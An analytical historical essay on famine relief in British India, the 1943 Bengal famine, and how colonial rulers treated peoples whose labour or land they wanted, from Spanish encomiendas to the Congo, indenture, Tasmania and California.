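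By July 1900, about one-fifth of the population of the Central Provinces depended on relief, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Statistics from these famines show that deaths rose less where relief was more extensive. This is fairly good evidence that relief worked, because officials had reason to send the most help to the places in greatest distress, which would tend to make relief look less effective than it was. Still, districts with energetic officials may also have had better roads or cleaner water, which could explain some of the difference in deaths.

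Private charity reached far fewer people. During a scarcity in the late 1890s, the landlord's kitchens on the Darbhanga estate in Bihar fed 25,000 to 30,000 people a day. Roy (2016) calculates in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* that this was about 1% of the affected population.

Dreze traces part of the failure to the government's stinginess. Wages on the relief works were so low that many people grew weak despite having work, which made them more likely to catch diseases. Crowding at worksites probably spread infection, as it had in Ireland. The droughts also undermined the commission's belief that India always had enough food. In 1896–97 prices rose across the country, and one contemporary estimated that the grain harvest fell 18 or 19 million tons short. The government still allowed exports and refused to buy grain abroad, insisting that its intervention would do "infinitely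 more harm than good".

The Codes also required more officials than the government employed. Roy found that a revenue officer could visit only a few dozen villages near his station, and fewer in the rainy season, when minor roads became almost impassable. Even with written instructions, many officers learned of a famine months late, when they saw emaciated people leaving their districts.

Two more commissions, in 1898 and 1901, studied what had gone wrong. Both rejected distance and residence tests, and the 1901 report favoured giving grain to people who couldn't work instead of making them come to kitchens. Alexander Loveday's *The History and Economics of Indian Famines* (1914) described relief works as so well organised that they could almost always provide some kind of work. Maharatna thinks more than two million people had died in the famine of 1907–08, only a few years before Loveday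 wrote.

### Why did droughts stop causing mass death?

India had no major drought famine between 1908 and independence in 1947. Larger harvests can't explain this, because official statistics show that food production per head fell by about a quarter from the years before the First World War to the years before the Second. The climate did not become much more favourable either.

Railways are one possible explanation. During the famine of 1860–61, grain cost four rupees a maund (about 82 pounds) in one market and a rupee and a half in another less than thirty miles away, because there was no road between them. A cart could carry food about a hundred miles across country in a drought, but trains could carry it two thousand. Roy reports research by Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson, who found that in an average district a shortage of rain greatly worsened famine before the railway arrived but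 had almost no effect afterwards.

Other evidence makes that result hard to accept as a full explanation. Railways had made grain prices nearly uniform across India by 1896, yet millions died over the next four years. Trains carry food to people who can pay for it, which may mean taking it away from those who can't. Sweeney, in *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914*, doubts how effective the railways were against famine, although they were the British Empire's largest investment programme. Dreze thinks they probably helped a good deal, but only when labourers had money to buy the food they brought.

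Roy puts more weight on knowledge. Over several decades, the government learned to forecast the monsoon, collect crop statistics and control epidemics, so it could respond sooner and more effectively. In a later paper, *Famines in India* (2021), he argues that drought had killed people more through lack of water than through lack of food. Thirsty people drank from polluted sources and caught cholera. Upper-caste villagers often kept the lower castes away from clean wells, and relief wages could not remedy this cruelty. Between about 1880 and 1930, new water supplies and campaigns for equal access to wells reduced the danger.

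These explanations are compatible, because a labourer needed relief works to earn money, railways to bring grain he could buy, and clean water to help him avoid cholera. In the 1890s there was often grain for him to buy, but not enough relief work or clean water. Nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed, and Dreze admits that even the effect of the Codes would be difficult to prove rigorously.

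### Who was to blame?

*The Origins of the Third World*, by the historian Mike Davis (2002), attributes the famines to both drought and imperial policy. Davis remarks that nature alone is rarely so deadly. Millions of Indian and Chinese farmers had recently begun growing crops for world markets, which left them more vulnerable when the rains failed.

Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, calculate that India suffered 50 to 165 million excess deaths between 1881 and 1920. They blame colonial policies that damaged Indian manufacturing and took food and raw materials out of the country. Their total covers far more than drought famines, since it includes the influenza epidemic of 1918 and high mortality in ordinary years.

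The range is so wide because it depends on the assumed normal death rate. In a country of about 290 million people, lowering that rate from 30 to 25 per thousand adds nearly 1.5 million excess deaths a year, or about 58 million over forty years. The total is therefore better evidence of how poor and unhealthy India was than of what any famine policy did.

Roy rejects what he calls the "colonial-mentality theory". His best argument is that colonialism by itself can't explain both the famines and their disappearance, because deaths from drought famines fell sharply in the early twentieth century but British rule lasted until 1947. He thinks the government lacked information, staff and money. In 1931 its tax revenue was only about 3% of GDP, though it spent a good deal of that on the army. In *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), he adds that historians can never know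 whether officials deliberately withheld relief, because officials disagreed with one another and did not always write down what they believed.

The economist Tamoghna Halder, also writing for Developing Economics, answers that attitudes did change under British rule. Official reports show hard-line followers of Malthus, who saw famine as a natural check on population, gradually losing influence to people who still believed in free trade but also wanted to save lives. Halder points to Temple, who gave generous relief in 1874 and very little in 1877. The state can't have lost most of its administrative knowledge in three years, so a lack of capacity doesn't easily explain Temple's change of policy.

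Cost explains some of the change, because the second famine covered a much larger area and relief on the Bihar scale would have been enormously expensive. But this does not justify a wage too low for a labourer to live on. India also exported record quantities of grain during the late Victorian famines, which Hickel and Sullivan use as a strong argument against the claim that the state was helpless. Roy cites a statistical study by Martin Ravallion in defence of free trade, but Halder quotes its conclusion that trade did little to protect Indians' rice consumption in the short run, when famine victims need help.

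Some of the harshest accusations need qualifying. Hickel and Sullivan repeat Davis's description of the 1876 relief centres as "extermination camps" and say that Lytton outlawed private charity. Any such ban can't have lasted long, because Digby's fund was operating during the famine. Hall-Matthews thinks Davis was wrong to attribute famine policy to Lytton. No one can say reliably whether earlier Indian rulers did better. Hickel and Sullivan quote the 1880 commission on a Mughal emperor who opened his treasury and sold grain cheaply, but Roy replies that there are no mortality records by which to judge the results.

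Roy is probably right that no government of the 1870s could have prevented all these deaths, but this one chose to do less than it could, as its critics argue. The number of people who died because of that choice is unknown.

### Why did the government bind itself to give relief?

Dreze calls the existing explanations for the Codes "extremely fragmented and speculative". He mentions political stability, tax revenue, genuine humanity, guilt over the ruin of Indian weaving, and concern about opinion in Britain.

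The need for land revenue explains the loans and tax relief for farmers, because a farmer who lost his cattle or died could not pay the tax. It explains much less of the help for landless labourers, who paid little of that tax and were normally plentiful. The government also had some reason to fear disorder, since famines led to grain riots and officials remembered the rebellion of 1857. But, as with the English parish pensions, fear of disorder doesn't explain relief to the bedridden.

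Officials' concern for their reputation fits the timing better. In 1866 officials in Orissa persistently refused to import food, which led to a disastrous famine. Critics attacked Temple for spending freely in Bihar in 1873–74. He economised in 1877, and newspapers, doctors and public meetings protested against the deaths. A written code could protect officials from both complaints, because it specified whom to help and how little to spend.

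Digby and many donors clearly felt sympathy too, and the deaths would not have embarrassed anyone if the public had not cared about the victims. But the Codes are weak evidence that the rulers were willing to make sacrifices, because Indian taxpayers paid most of the bill. The government also kept wages low, and many people died as a result. The strongest sign of a duty beyond self-interest is the free relief for people who could not work, though even there officials worried constantly about giving too much.

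The Codes made survival depend less on the feelings of whoever was in charge. An official who disliked spending money still had instructions to open relief works, and his superiors could ask why he hadn't. But the duty took full effect only after officials declared a famine, and the government deliberately avoided declaring one in Bengal in 1943.

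## Why did famine return to Bengal in 1943?

Japanese forces captured Rangoon, the capital of British Burma, in March 1942, and Burmese rice stopped reaching India. Bengal had bought little of it, but Ceylon and western India had relied on it and now turned to Bengal. In the first seven months of 1941, Bengal imported 296,000 tons more rice than it exported, but in the same months of 1942 it exported 185,000 tons more than it imported, according to the official Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* (1945). In January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, wrote that he had told Bengal's chief minister to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short" (quoted in Ó Gráda 2010, *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*).

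### From invasion scare to famine

On military advice, officials removed rice they considered surplus from the coastal districts, and took away or destroyed boats that an invader might use. Of 66,563 boats large enough to carry ten people, only 20,417 were still in the area by late November 1942. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* says that Japanese forces were too thinly spread to risk an invasion. Boats were the main form of transport in these districts, and fishermen who lost theirs suffered badly in the famine. The army also took over the homes and land of more than 30,000 families.

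The price of coarse rice in Calcutta rose from less than 6 rupees a maund in January 1942 to 8 by July. The provincial government set a maximum price well below the market price, and rice disappeared from the market. In October a cyclone and three tidal waves struck western Bengal, and crop disease then did further damage. The winter harvest normally fed the province for about 38 weeks, but this one was enough for only 29.

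Traders who expected a shortage bought heavily. In December 1942 Japanese aircraft bombed Calcutta, many grain shops closed, and the government seized dealers' stocks to feed the city. In March 1943 the government feared that Calcutta would run out of food within a fortnight and stopped controlling wholesale prices. It tried to control them again in August, but by the autumn black-market rice cost 40 rupees a maund in Calcutta and nearly twice that in parts of eastern Bengal. Other prices also rose during the war, and rural wages did not keep up.

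The commission estimated that 6 million people, a tenth of the population, suffered seriously and that about 1.5 million died of hunger or disease. Registered deaths in 1943 were about 690,000 above the average of the previous five years. The commissioners raised this to a million because some of the village watchmen who reported deaths had died or deserted, and many victims had died on the road. They then added more than 400,000 excess deaths from the first half of 1944. Later estimates are higher, at about 2 million to 3 million, mainly because they allow for more unreported deaths and count deaths after June 1944.

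### A labourer's wage and the price of rice

The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the famine as a boy, explained it in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) through entitlements. A person's entitlement is the food he can lawfully obtain by growing it, buying it with what he earns or owns, or receiving it from the state. People starve when their entitlements collapse, which can happen even if the total food supply has hardly changed.

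Suppose a labourer earns 10 rupees a month and his family needs one maund, or 82 pounds, of rice. At the price of January 1942, this costs a little over half his wages. A year later, at 12½ rupees a maund, his whole wage buys only 66 pounds. At 40 rupees it buys about 20 pounds, or 11 ounces a day for the whole family. Even if his employer then doubles his pay, he can afford only half of what they need. A farmer who eats his own rice is unaffected by the price, and one with a surplus to sell makes a large profit.

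Sen argued that Bengal had enough food for everyone in 1943 and that wartime speculation turned a minor shortfall into a disaster. Ministers had also blamed hoarders, and in June and August 1943 they ordered searches for hidden rice. In Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah, 2,850 officers inspected a quarter of a million premises and found about a month's supply of food. The search of the countryside found some 300,000 tons, but the Bengal government admitted that hardly any of it was surplus.

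Ó Gráda concludes that there were no large hoards of rice. If there had been, he argues, merchants would have sold them when a good harvest arrived in December, and the price would have fallen further than it did. The police also readily found people who hoarded or overcharged for other goods, but only 43 of the 622 prosecutions in July 1943 concerned rice.

The commission thought the province was short of about three weeks' supply, but it pointed out that people who grew enough rice for themselves would not go short. If they made up half the population and kept a full 52 weeks' supply, everyone else would have only 46 weeks' worth, leaving them six weeks short instead of three. If the growers kept a little extra for safety, everyone else would have even less. A real but modest shortage can therefore cause the collapse in entitlements that Sen described, even without large hoards.

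The geography of the famine fits this combined explanation. The harvest fell most in the west, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east, which normally had to buy rice from elsewhere. Too little rice moved from west to east, even though it sold for much more in the east.

In *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019), Mishra and colleagues reconstructed soil moisture in India and linked five of six major famines to drought, all except the 1943 famine. In Al Jazeera's *Churchill's policies to blame for 1943 Bengal famine* (2019), Mishra called that famine the result of "a complete policy failure". His team's evidence rules out drought as the cause but not a bad harvest, because cyclones and fungus can ruin rice even when the soil is wet.

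### Why did the government not declare a famine?

The Famine Codes gave people money and relied on merchants to bring them food. In 1943 merchants could not do this, because neighbouring provinces had restricted exports to protect their own supplies. Under a plan drawn up in Delhi, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in a year, but it received 44,000 in the first seven months. Without more rice, handing out money would mostly have raised the price.

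The Bengal government later gave this as its reason for not declaring a famine. Until June, however, its reason was that a declaration would contradict its own assurances that there was no shortage. H. S. Suhrawardy, the minister for civil supplies, called for officials to preach "sufficiency" endlessly. He thought talk of shortages would cause panic and encourage hoarding. Delhi and London were also pressing him to say there was enough food.

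The Famine Inquiry Commission thought the government should have declared a famine. The Famine Codes would then have required regular reports from every district and a commissioner with full powers over relief, and the declaration might have made people elsewhere in India more sympathetic. Local officers had reported distress since early 1943, but they received no orders to organise relief until 20 August. At one stage the provincial government limited relief spending to save money.

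### Who got the rice in Calcutta?

The authorities had been much quicker to protect Calcutta's workers. Up to a million people there produced more than half of India's war supplies. When food ran short in the summer of 1942, the Bengal Chamber of Commerce began buying it in bulk for its members' workers, with the government's approval. Workers paid the controlled prices of August 1942, and their employers covered the difference. By December the scheme supplied about a million people, including the workers' families. Other businesses, the railways, the port and government departments made similar arrangements for another 470,000 employees.

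Officials called these groups the "priority classes". The government wanted to keep up their morale and make sure they came to work. Most employers' shops received about ten pounds of rice a week for each worker, but those at dockyards and engineering works received about fourteen, partly because a cut might have caused labour trouble.

In 1943 the Bengal government handled about 206,000 tons of food in Calcutta, of which 141,000 tons stayed in the city. Two of the five commissioners thought the government should have sent more to the countryside. One of them, Sir Manilal Nanavati, wrote that "not a single man died of starvation from the population of Greater Calcutta". The majority replied that if the city had gone hungry, its buyers would have bought more rice from the villages and pushed the price even higher. They may have been right, given that the government had lost control of the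 market, but the government had still decided to feed Calcutta first.

By October about 100,000 starving villagers had reached Calcutta. They begged at hotel kitchens, searched bins for scraps and died on the pavements of the busiest streets. Some residents gave them food, and the Bengali public gave generously to relief funds, though witnesses complained bitterly that the rich were indifferent. From September public kitchens gave every destitute person a small cooked meal each day. Officials then began moving these people out of the city, at first in police lorries, and families lost one another.

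This comes close to a direct test of whether elites helped people because they needed them or because they sympathised with them. A dock worker had a guaranteed ration, while a villager lying in the same city did not. The workers were useful and could strike. Distance can't explain the difference, and neither can shared language or origin, because many of the protected workers came from other provinces, while the villagers were Bengalis under a Bengali ministry. The ministers may also have believed that losing the war would kill more people than the famine, and they did open shops where anyone in the city could queue for cheap rice. But a landless labourer in the countryside had little to offer the war effort and was the last to receive help.

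### Churchill's cabinet and the ships

Only London could provide ships to bring grain from abroad. Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India, spent months insisting that the problem was hoarding. In July 1943 Linlithgow urgently demanded imports, and Amery supported him. On 31 July the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who directed the war, again blamed hoarders. It offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to be held in Ceylon until further instructions. That much wheat would have given the 6 million worst-affected people a pound a day for less than three weeks.

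In September the minister for war transport told Amery that he had too few ships even for the military operations already planned. General Auchinleck, who commanded British forces in India, replied that food was at least as important to him as munitions. On 24 September the War Cabinet refused to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

Madhusree Mukerjee, in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010), blames Winston Churchill and his adviser Lord Cherwell. She argues that they kept ships and grain for British stockpiles and for the future relief of Europe while Bengal starved. Churchill's own remarks support her view of his attitude. Amery's diary records Churchill saying that the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" mattered less than that of "sturdy Greeks". When Amery pleaded for ships again in November, Churchill began by complaining that Indians bred "like rabbits".

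Churchill's defenders reply that the Allies were desperately short of ships and fighting on several fronts, and that in April 1944 he asked President Roosevelt for American ships to carry Australian wheat to India, which Roosevelt refused. That request shows some concern, though he made it months after deaths had peaked. Auchinleck also knew that ships were short, and he still wanted food to have an equal claim on them. Ó Gráda blames the famine mainly on a lack of political will to divert food from the war effort, and thinks Churchill's lack of empathy for India made a difference.

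Amery and Auchinleck had presented relief as a military necessity. Amery warned that the famine threatened supplies, troop movements and morale. This suggests they did not expect pity alone to persuade the cabinet. Their appeal to Britain's own interest also failed.

### The photographs and the army

*The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, had supported the official line for months and criticised traders. In July it began to change its position, and on 22 August it published photographs of starving people in the city. Newspapers in Britain and America later printed similar pictures.

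The effect of the photographs is hard to isolate. Bengal's government had issued its relief orders two days before they appeared, and the War Cabinet refused to divert ships a month after. But wartime censorship seems to have kept most of the British public from learning about the famine until the second half of September. Calcutta did receive more food in the last three months of 1943, when 176,000 tons of wheat arrived, about as much as in the previous nine months. Much of that grain stayed in the city because Bengal's government had not arranged enough lorries, staff or storage. The government had turned down Delhi's offer of help in September, and by the end of the year grain lay under tarpaulins in the botanical gardens.

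Lord Wavell replaced Linlithgow as viceroy in October, visited Bengal almost immediately and called in the army. Several thousand soldiers loaded sacks, guarded trains and drove food to the villages. By mid-December they had handled 24,000 tons. The army also repaired more than 2,000 of the boats that officials had taken from their owners the year before. The commission believed that considerably fewer people would have died if the army had come in September. Deaths peaked in December, when malaria was at its worst, even though a large harvest was coming in.

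### Do elections and newspapers prevent famine?

Sen also argued more broadly that famines are unlikely in a democracy, because a free press exposes them and governments fear losing the next election. Independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on the scale of 1943. Ó Gráda cites Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that Indian states with more newspaper readers and more accountable politicians gave more generous disaster relief.

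Bengal in 1943 had some of these protections. The opposition in its elected assembly demanded a declaration of famine in July, and newspapers printed a good deal of criticism despite the censors. But the ministers who controlled the ships answered to voters in Britain, and Bengalis could not remove them.

Other cases fit Sen's claim less well. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, a year after a general election. The government counted 27,000 deaths, while independent estimates go as high as 1.5 million. Critics also cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Sen's supporters can answer that these were new or fragile democracies, but the claim becomes less useful if every country that fails to prevent famine is excluded from the category. Sen himself conceded that democratic India had done much less about ordinary malnutrition, which kills people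 steadily and seldom makes headlines.

Sympathy matters even where governments are elected, because famine victims are usually a minority. If the 6 million worst-affected Bengalis had all been able to vote, they would still have been only a tenth of the population. A government loses office over a famine mainly when people who have enough to eat are angry about it, and many of them are angry because they feel for the victims. Newspapers help by showing them the suffering. Elections then give unsympathetic politicians a reason to act on other people's sympathy. If voters resent the victims instead, as many British voters did in 1847, electoral pressure works against relief.

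Elections also do little for people who starve under a government or army they cannot vote out. Alex de Waal argued in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that famine deaths had fallen enormously in previous decades, and that the famines now returning were caused largely by political and military leaders. International monitors confirmed famine in parts of Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025, though Israel rejected the finding on Gaza. Both places were at war, and people around the world had been seeing pictures of hungry children in Gaza for months.

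## How did colonial rulers treat people whose labour they wanted, and people whose land alone they wanted?

During the Bengal famine, Calcutta's dock workers could strike or look for other work, so their usefulness gave them some power. The rulers of many colonies needed workers just as badly, but had enough soldiers to stop them from leaving. In other colonies, settlers wanted land and had little use for the people already living on it. If being needed protects people, rulers who depended on local labour should have treated the inhabitants much better than those who did not.

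### Why employers coerce scarce workers

The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer argued in 1900 that plentiful land and scarce labour can lead to slavery, though we might expect workers to gain when employers have to compete for them. The economist Evsey Domar revived the argument in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969).

Suppose a family can grow 30 sacks of grain a year on free land nearby, and needs 12 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer at least 30 sacks, which is everything it would produce for him, so he makes no profit. If he can stop the family from leaving, he can give it 12 sacks and keep 18. If the population then grows until no free land is left and people will work for 12 sacks, he can let his serfs become free, "provided they stay poor", as Domar put it, because free labourers cost him no more than serfs.

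Evsey Domar argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work can't all exist together, though any two can. His main example is Russia, where peasants could move freely before 1550. The state needed large armies and paid its soldiers in land, but the land earned them little without peasants, who were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. Within a century the government had bound the peasants to their landlords.

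Domar admitted that free land isn't enough to cause serfdom, because a government must also be willing to use force on the landowners' behalf. The American North, for example, had plenty of land but mostly family farms. The Black Death of the 1340s is harder for his theory to explain. As *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts, the historian Robert Brenner objected that plague killed a similar share of people in western and eastern Europe, yet coercion declined in the west. Domar suggested that English landowners were too divided to restore serfdom, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

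*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, separates two effects of labour scarcity. It raises the price of what workers produce, which gives employers more reason to coerce them. It also improves the workers' alternatives, such as a job in a town, which makes them harder to hold. Whether coercion increases depends on which effect is larger. Klein and Ogilvie found that economic conditions helped shape serfdom in Bohemia, though politics mattered too.

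An elite's dependence on a group therefore helps the group most when its members can refuse to work. If they can't, the elite's need for them is a reason to keep them captive.

### Las Casas and the New Laws

Spain's conquerors in the Americas received *encomiendas*, grants that let them demand labour and tribute from particular Indigenous communities. In return they were supposed to protect these people and teach them Christianity. But on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, colonists worked people to death in gold mines and fields, and epidemics later killed many of those who remained. Nobody knows how many people lived there in 1492, but an official count in 1514 found only about 26,000. The colonists still needed labour, so they raided the Bahamas for slaves until hardly anyone was left there, and bought enslaved Africans.

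Bartolomé de las Casas gave up his encomienda in Cuba in 1514, later became a Dominican friar, and campaigned for the Indigenous population until his death in 1566. He at first proposed replacing Indigenous labourers with African slaves, which he came to regret. His accounts of atrocities helped persuade Emperor Charles V to issue the New Laws in November 1542. The laws banned enslaving Indians and granting new encomiendas, and returned existing ones to the Crown when the holder died.

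Las Casas had given up his own income, so he probably acted from sympathy or religious duty. The emperor's motives are less clear. He had asked theologians whether the conquests were just, but he also wanted people kept alive to pay tribute, and he did not want the conquerors to become hereditary lords.

Colonists in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro and killed the viceroy in battle in 1546. In Mexico, a royal inspector suspended the most hated rules before anyone took up arms. Charles had already given way in October 1545, when he allowed heirs to inherit encomiendas again. But he kept the ban on enslaving Indians, and in 1549 he forbade encomienda holders to take labour in place of tribute.

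The colony still needed workers, and the reforms had restrained private masters more than the state. From the 1570s, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo made Andean communities send roughly 13,000 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí. The men were paid less than free miners and could not refuse the work.

### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 as his personal possession. When bicycle and car tyres created a demand for rubber in the 1890s, his officials claimed the forests and made villagers collect wild rubber as a tax. Villagers had their own fields and little reason to do this dangerous work for such small payment. Soldiers and company guards took women hostage, flogged people and burned villages. Some cut off hands to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges.

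Roger Casement, the British consul, travelled up the river in 1903 and collected testimony from victims. He reported that the population of Bolobo had shrunk from about 40,000 to 7,000 or 8,000. He blamed sleeping sickness for part of such losses along the river. Estimates of the total deaths under Leopold run as high as 10 million, but they are very uncertain because there was no census.

The British government published Casement's report in February 1904. A month later E. D. Morel, a former shipping clerk, launched the Congo Reform Association. He had noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo but returned with mainly guns and ammunition, and had concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. At public meetings, missionaries showed photographs of mutilated people. Some Liverpool merchants supported Morel because Leopold's monopoly excluded them, but most people at these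 meetings had no stake in the trade. Leopold appointed his own commission, which confirmed many of the charges in 1905, and Belgium annexed the territory in 1908.

This is good evidence that people can feel for distant strangers of another race. However, supporting the campaign required little sacrifice, because its target was a foreign king and British taxpayers did not have to replace his income.

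Between 1910 and 1912 the Belgian government abolished the rubber tax in stages and allowed Africans to sell forest produce. The killing and mutilation declined greatly. By then the old system was also becoming less profitable, because the wild vines were running out in many districts and Asian plantations were producing cheaper rubber. But many Congolese still could not refuse to work. The government introduced a money tax, which many men could pay only by working for Europeans. Officials helped recruit labour for copper mines and palm-oil companies, often by force, and from 1917 they compelled villagers to grow cotton.

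### Indian workers under contract

Britain's abolition of slavery in the 1830s left sugar planters without a captive workforce. In British Guiana and Trinidad, many freed people moved off the estates to land of their own. In Barbados, where plantations covered nearly all the land, most had to stay and work for low wages. Planters in British Guiana brought in about 240,000 workers from India over the following decades, while those in Barbados brought in almost none. Both differences are what we would expect from Domar's argument.

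From 1834 to 1917, about 1.3 million Indians went to Mauritius, the Caribbean, Natal, Fiji and other colonies as indentured workers, usually on five-year contracts. A worker who left the estate without permission or failed to finish his tasks could go to prison. The law required medical care and a minimum wage, and ships' surgeons earned a fee for each passenger who landed alive. These rules gave the workers more protection than slaves had received, though employers often broke them. Anti-slavery campaigners got the traffic suspended in the late 1830s, but the government allowed it to resume a few years later.

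In 1912 the nationalist politician G. K. Gokhale asked India's legislative council to prohibit indenture, and the official majority voted him down. C. F. Andrews and W. W. Pearson then investigated Fiji and reported in 1916 on suicides and the sexual exploitation of women. Nationalists and women's groups organised protests across India. The viceroy accepted abolition in principle but planned to delay it. Mohandas Gandhi and others threatened a mass campaign. In March 1917 the government stopped recruitment as a wartime measure, and Fiji released its last indentured workers on 1 January 1920.

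Fiji's planters still wanted Indian labourers, so a fall in demand can't explain why indenture ended when it did. The government needed Indian soldiers and wanted India quiet during the First World War, and it could satisfy the protesters while the planters bore most of the loss. Sympathy mattered because millions of Indians, whose cooperation the government needed, felt insulted by the treatment of a few thousand labourers in Fiji.

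### Tasmania

When the British settled Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. Convicts did most of the colonists' work. Sealers and settlers abducted Aboriginal women and children, but the colony's landowners mainly wanted pasture for sheep. The sheep displaced the kangaroos that Aboriginal people hunted.

In the 1820s Aboriginal Tasmanians fought back in what became known as the Black War. Roving parties of white men hunted them down, according to *In the 1800s, colonisers attempted to listen to First Nations people*. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the survivors onto a peninsula, but they caught only two people.

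Arthur felt some sympathy for the people he was fighting. He wrote in 1833 that driving a "noble-minded race" from its hunting grounds was so distressing that he would make "almost any prudent sacrifice" to compensate for it. An official committee in the colony had recommended removing the whole Aboriginal population for everyone's safety, warning that settlers would otherwise take violent steps themselves. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender, and the government took them to Flinders Island. About 200 people passed through the settlement there, and only 47 were alive when it closed in 1847. Other Tasmanians survived in the sealing communities of the Bass Strait islands, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

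The authorities spent money on food and shelter for people they could have left to the settlers. Giving back enough land for them to live on would have helped them most, but Arthur would not consider it.

### California from 1846 to 1873

The historian Benjamin Madley writes in *An American Genocide* (2016) that California's Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 in these years. Before the discovery of gold in 1848, Indians had worked as field hands and cowboys for the 13,000 or 14,000 non-Indians there. By 1860 more than 360,000 newcomers had arrived, according to *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, a lecture summary from the USC Shoah Foundation. The newcomers wanted gold, farmland and game, and could supply most of their own labour.

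Madley counts 370 massacres and estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indians, and probably more. Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians. The known killings account for roughly a tenth of the population decline, and disease, hunger and displacement account for much of the rest. Officials caused some of the hunger. At the Round Valley Reservation in 1860, Indian workers received between 160 and 390 calories a day while hundreds of cattle grazed nearby.

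Some Californians still wanted Indian labour. An 1850 act let people take custody of an Indian child, and keep anything the child earned, until the age of 18 for boys and 15 for girls (Johnston-Dodds 2002, *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians*). A justice of the peace only had to be satisfied that nobody had used force to get the child. Officials could also arrest an Indian for loitering or begging and hire him out to the highest bidder. *California and Unfree Labor* traces the act to forced labour under Spanish and Mexican rule.

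Employers' demand for labour did not protect Indians from other settlers. After Indians killed two ranchers in 1849, vigilantes began their revenge by murdering farm and ranch workers in the Napa and Sonoma valleys. The demand may even have encouraged violence, since a raider could kill the parents and sell the children. Madley reports that 3,000 to 4,000 children were taken from their communities between 1850 and 1868.

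Governor Peter Burnett told the California legislature in January 1851 to expect a "war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct. He expressed "painful regret" but thought the outcome "beyond the power or wisdom of man to avert", as quoted in *California and the Indian Wars* (2002), an extract from Johnston-Dodds's report. Madley treats the message as evidence of genocidal intent. The message alone could be read as a prediction, but the state then paid for much of the war. Claims for militia expeditions came to almost $1.3 million between 1851 and 1859, and Congress later covered many of the costs. Most state legislators also opposed 18 treaties that federal agents had negotiated with the Indians. The U.S. Senate never ratified the treaties, and they remained secret until 1905.

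Some California legislators were horrified. In 1860 most members of a committee on the violence in Mendocino County refused to call it a war, because the Indians had put up so little resistance. The same legislature made it easier to indenture Indians.

### Does settlement always remove the inhabitants?

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, the historian Patrick Wolfe (2006) argued that settlers' treatment of Indigenous people follows from what the settlers want. A colonist who lives off Indigenous labour needs the workers to stay, but a settler who wants to farm the land himself needs them gone. Wolfe called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal", because settlers can also remove a people by expelling them, confining them to reserves or absorbing their children into white society. He described invasion as "a structure not an event",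 meaning that the pressure to remove Indigenous people continues long after the first conquest.

Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, collects several objections:

- The theory can mistake what settlers intended for what happened, and neglect Indigenous people's ability to resist, bargain and survive.
- Wolfe's model fits Australia and North America, where settlers became the majority. French Algeria and South Africa also had large settler populations, but he and his followers gave them a minor place in the theory.
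- Settlers often wanted both land and labour. Colonists in Kenya took African land and relied on African chiefs to supply workers by force.
- Settlers had conflicting interests, and so did Indigenous people. Convicts, slaves and indentured migrants do not fit neatly on either side.

The California evidence supports the third objection, since people there killed and enslaved members of the same communities. South Africa may support Wolfe's contrast, because white farmers and mine owners depended on African workers and never tried to remove the whole African population. But Africans far outnumbered the settlers and had more resistance to Old World diseases than Indigenous people in Australia or the Americas, so their survival might have had little to do with the settlers' need for their labour.

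*Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* mentions Fiji as a place where the native society accommodated the invaders, though not without harm. Arthur Gordon, its governor from 1875, restricted the sale of Fijian land and the recruitment of Fijians for plantations. This restraint was unusual, though he also wanted to avoid a war like those in New Zealand. The planters still needed workers, so Gordon's protection of Fijians depended partly on the indentured labourers they got from India from 1879.

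### The Select Committee on Aborigines

Campaigners against slavery had more influence in Britain in the 1830s than ever before, and after winning emancipation many of them took up the cause of Indigenous peoples. Lester and Dussart (2014), in *Colonization and humanitarianism*, call it a paradox that this happened just as British settlers were seizing land on a huge scale. In July 1834 the House of Commons unanimously asked the king to secure justice for the native inhabitants of British colonies, but in August Parliament passed an act to found South Australia that described the land as "waste and unoccupied".

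Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the parliamentary campaign against slavery, chaired a select committee on the treatment of Indigenous peoples in British settlements from 1835 to 1837. It heard from missionaries, officials, soldiers and Indigenous witnesses. In its report, the committee declared that native inhabitants had "an incontrovertible right to their own soil", and complained that Europeans punished people as aggressors for trying to live in their own country. It concluded that the British had exterminated the natives of Newfoundland. The committee also argued that fair treatment would be cheaper and better for trade, so it evidently did not expect compassion alone to persuade Parliament.

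Towards Truth's *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes (British Settlements)* notes that the committee's first proposal was to make each colony's executive government responsible for protecting Indigenous people. The committee did not trust the colonial legislatures, which settlers dominated. According to Cazzola, protection also meant banning private land sales and rejecting treaties, on the grounds that the two sides were too unequal to bargain fairly. This could save Indigenous people from fraud, but it also denied them a way to negotiate for themselves.

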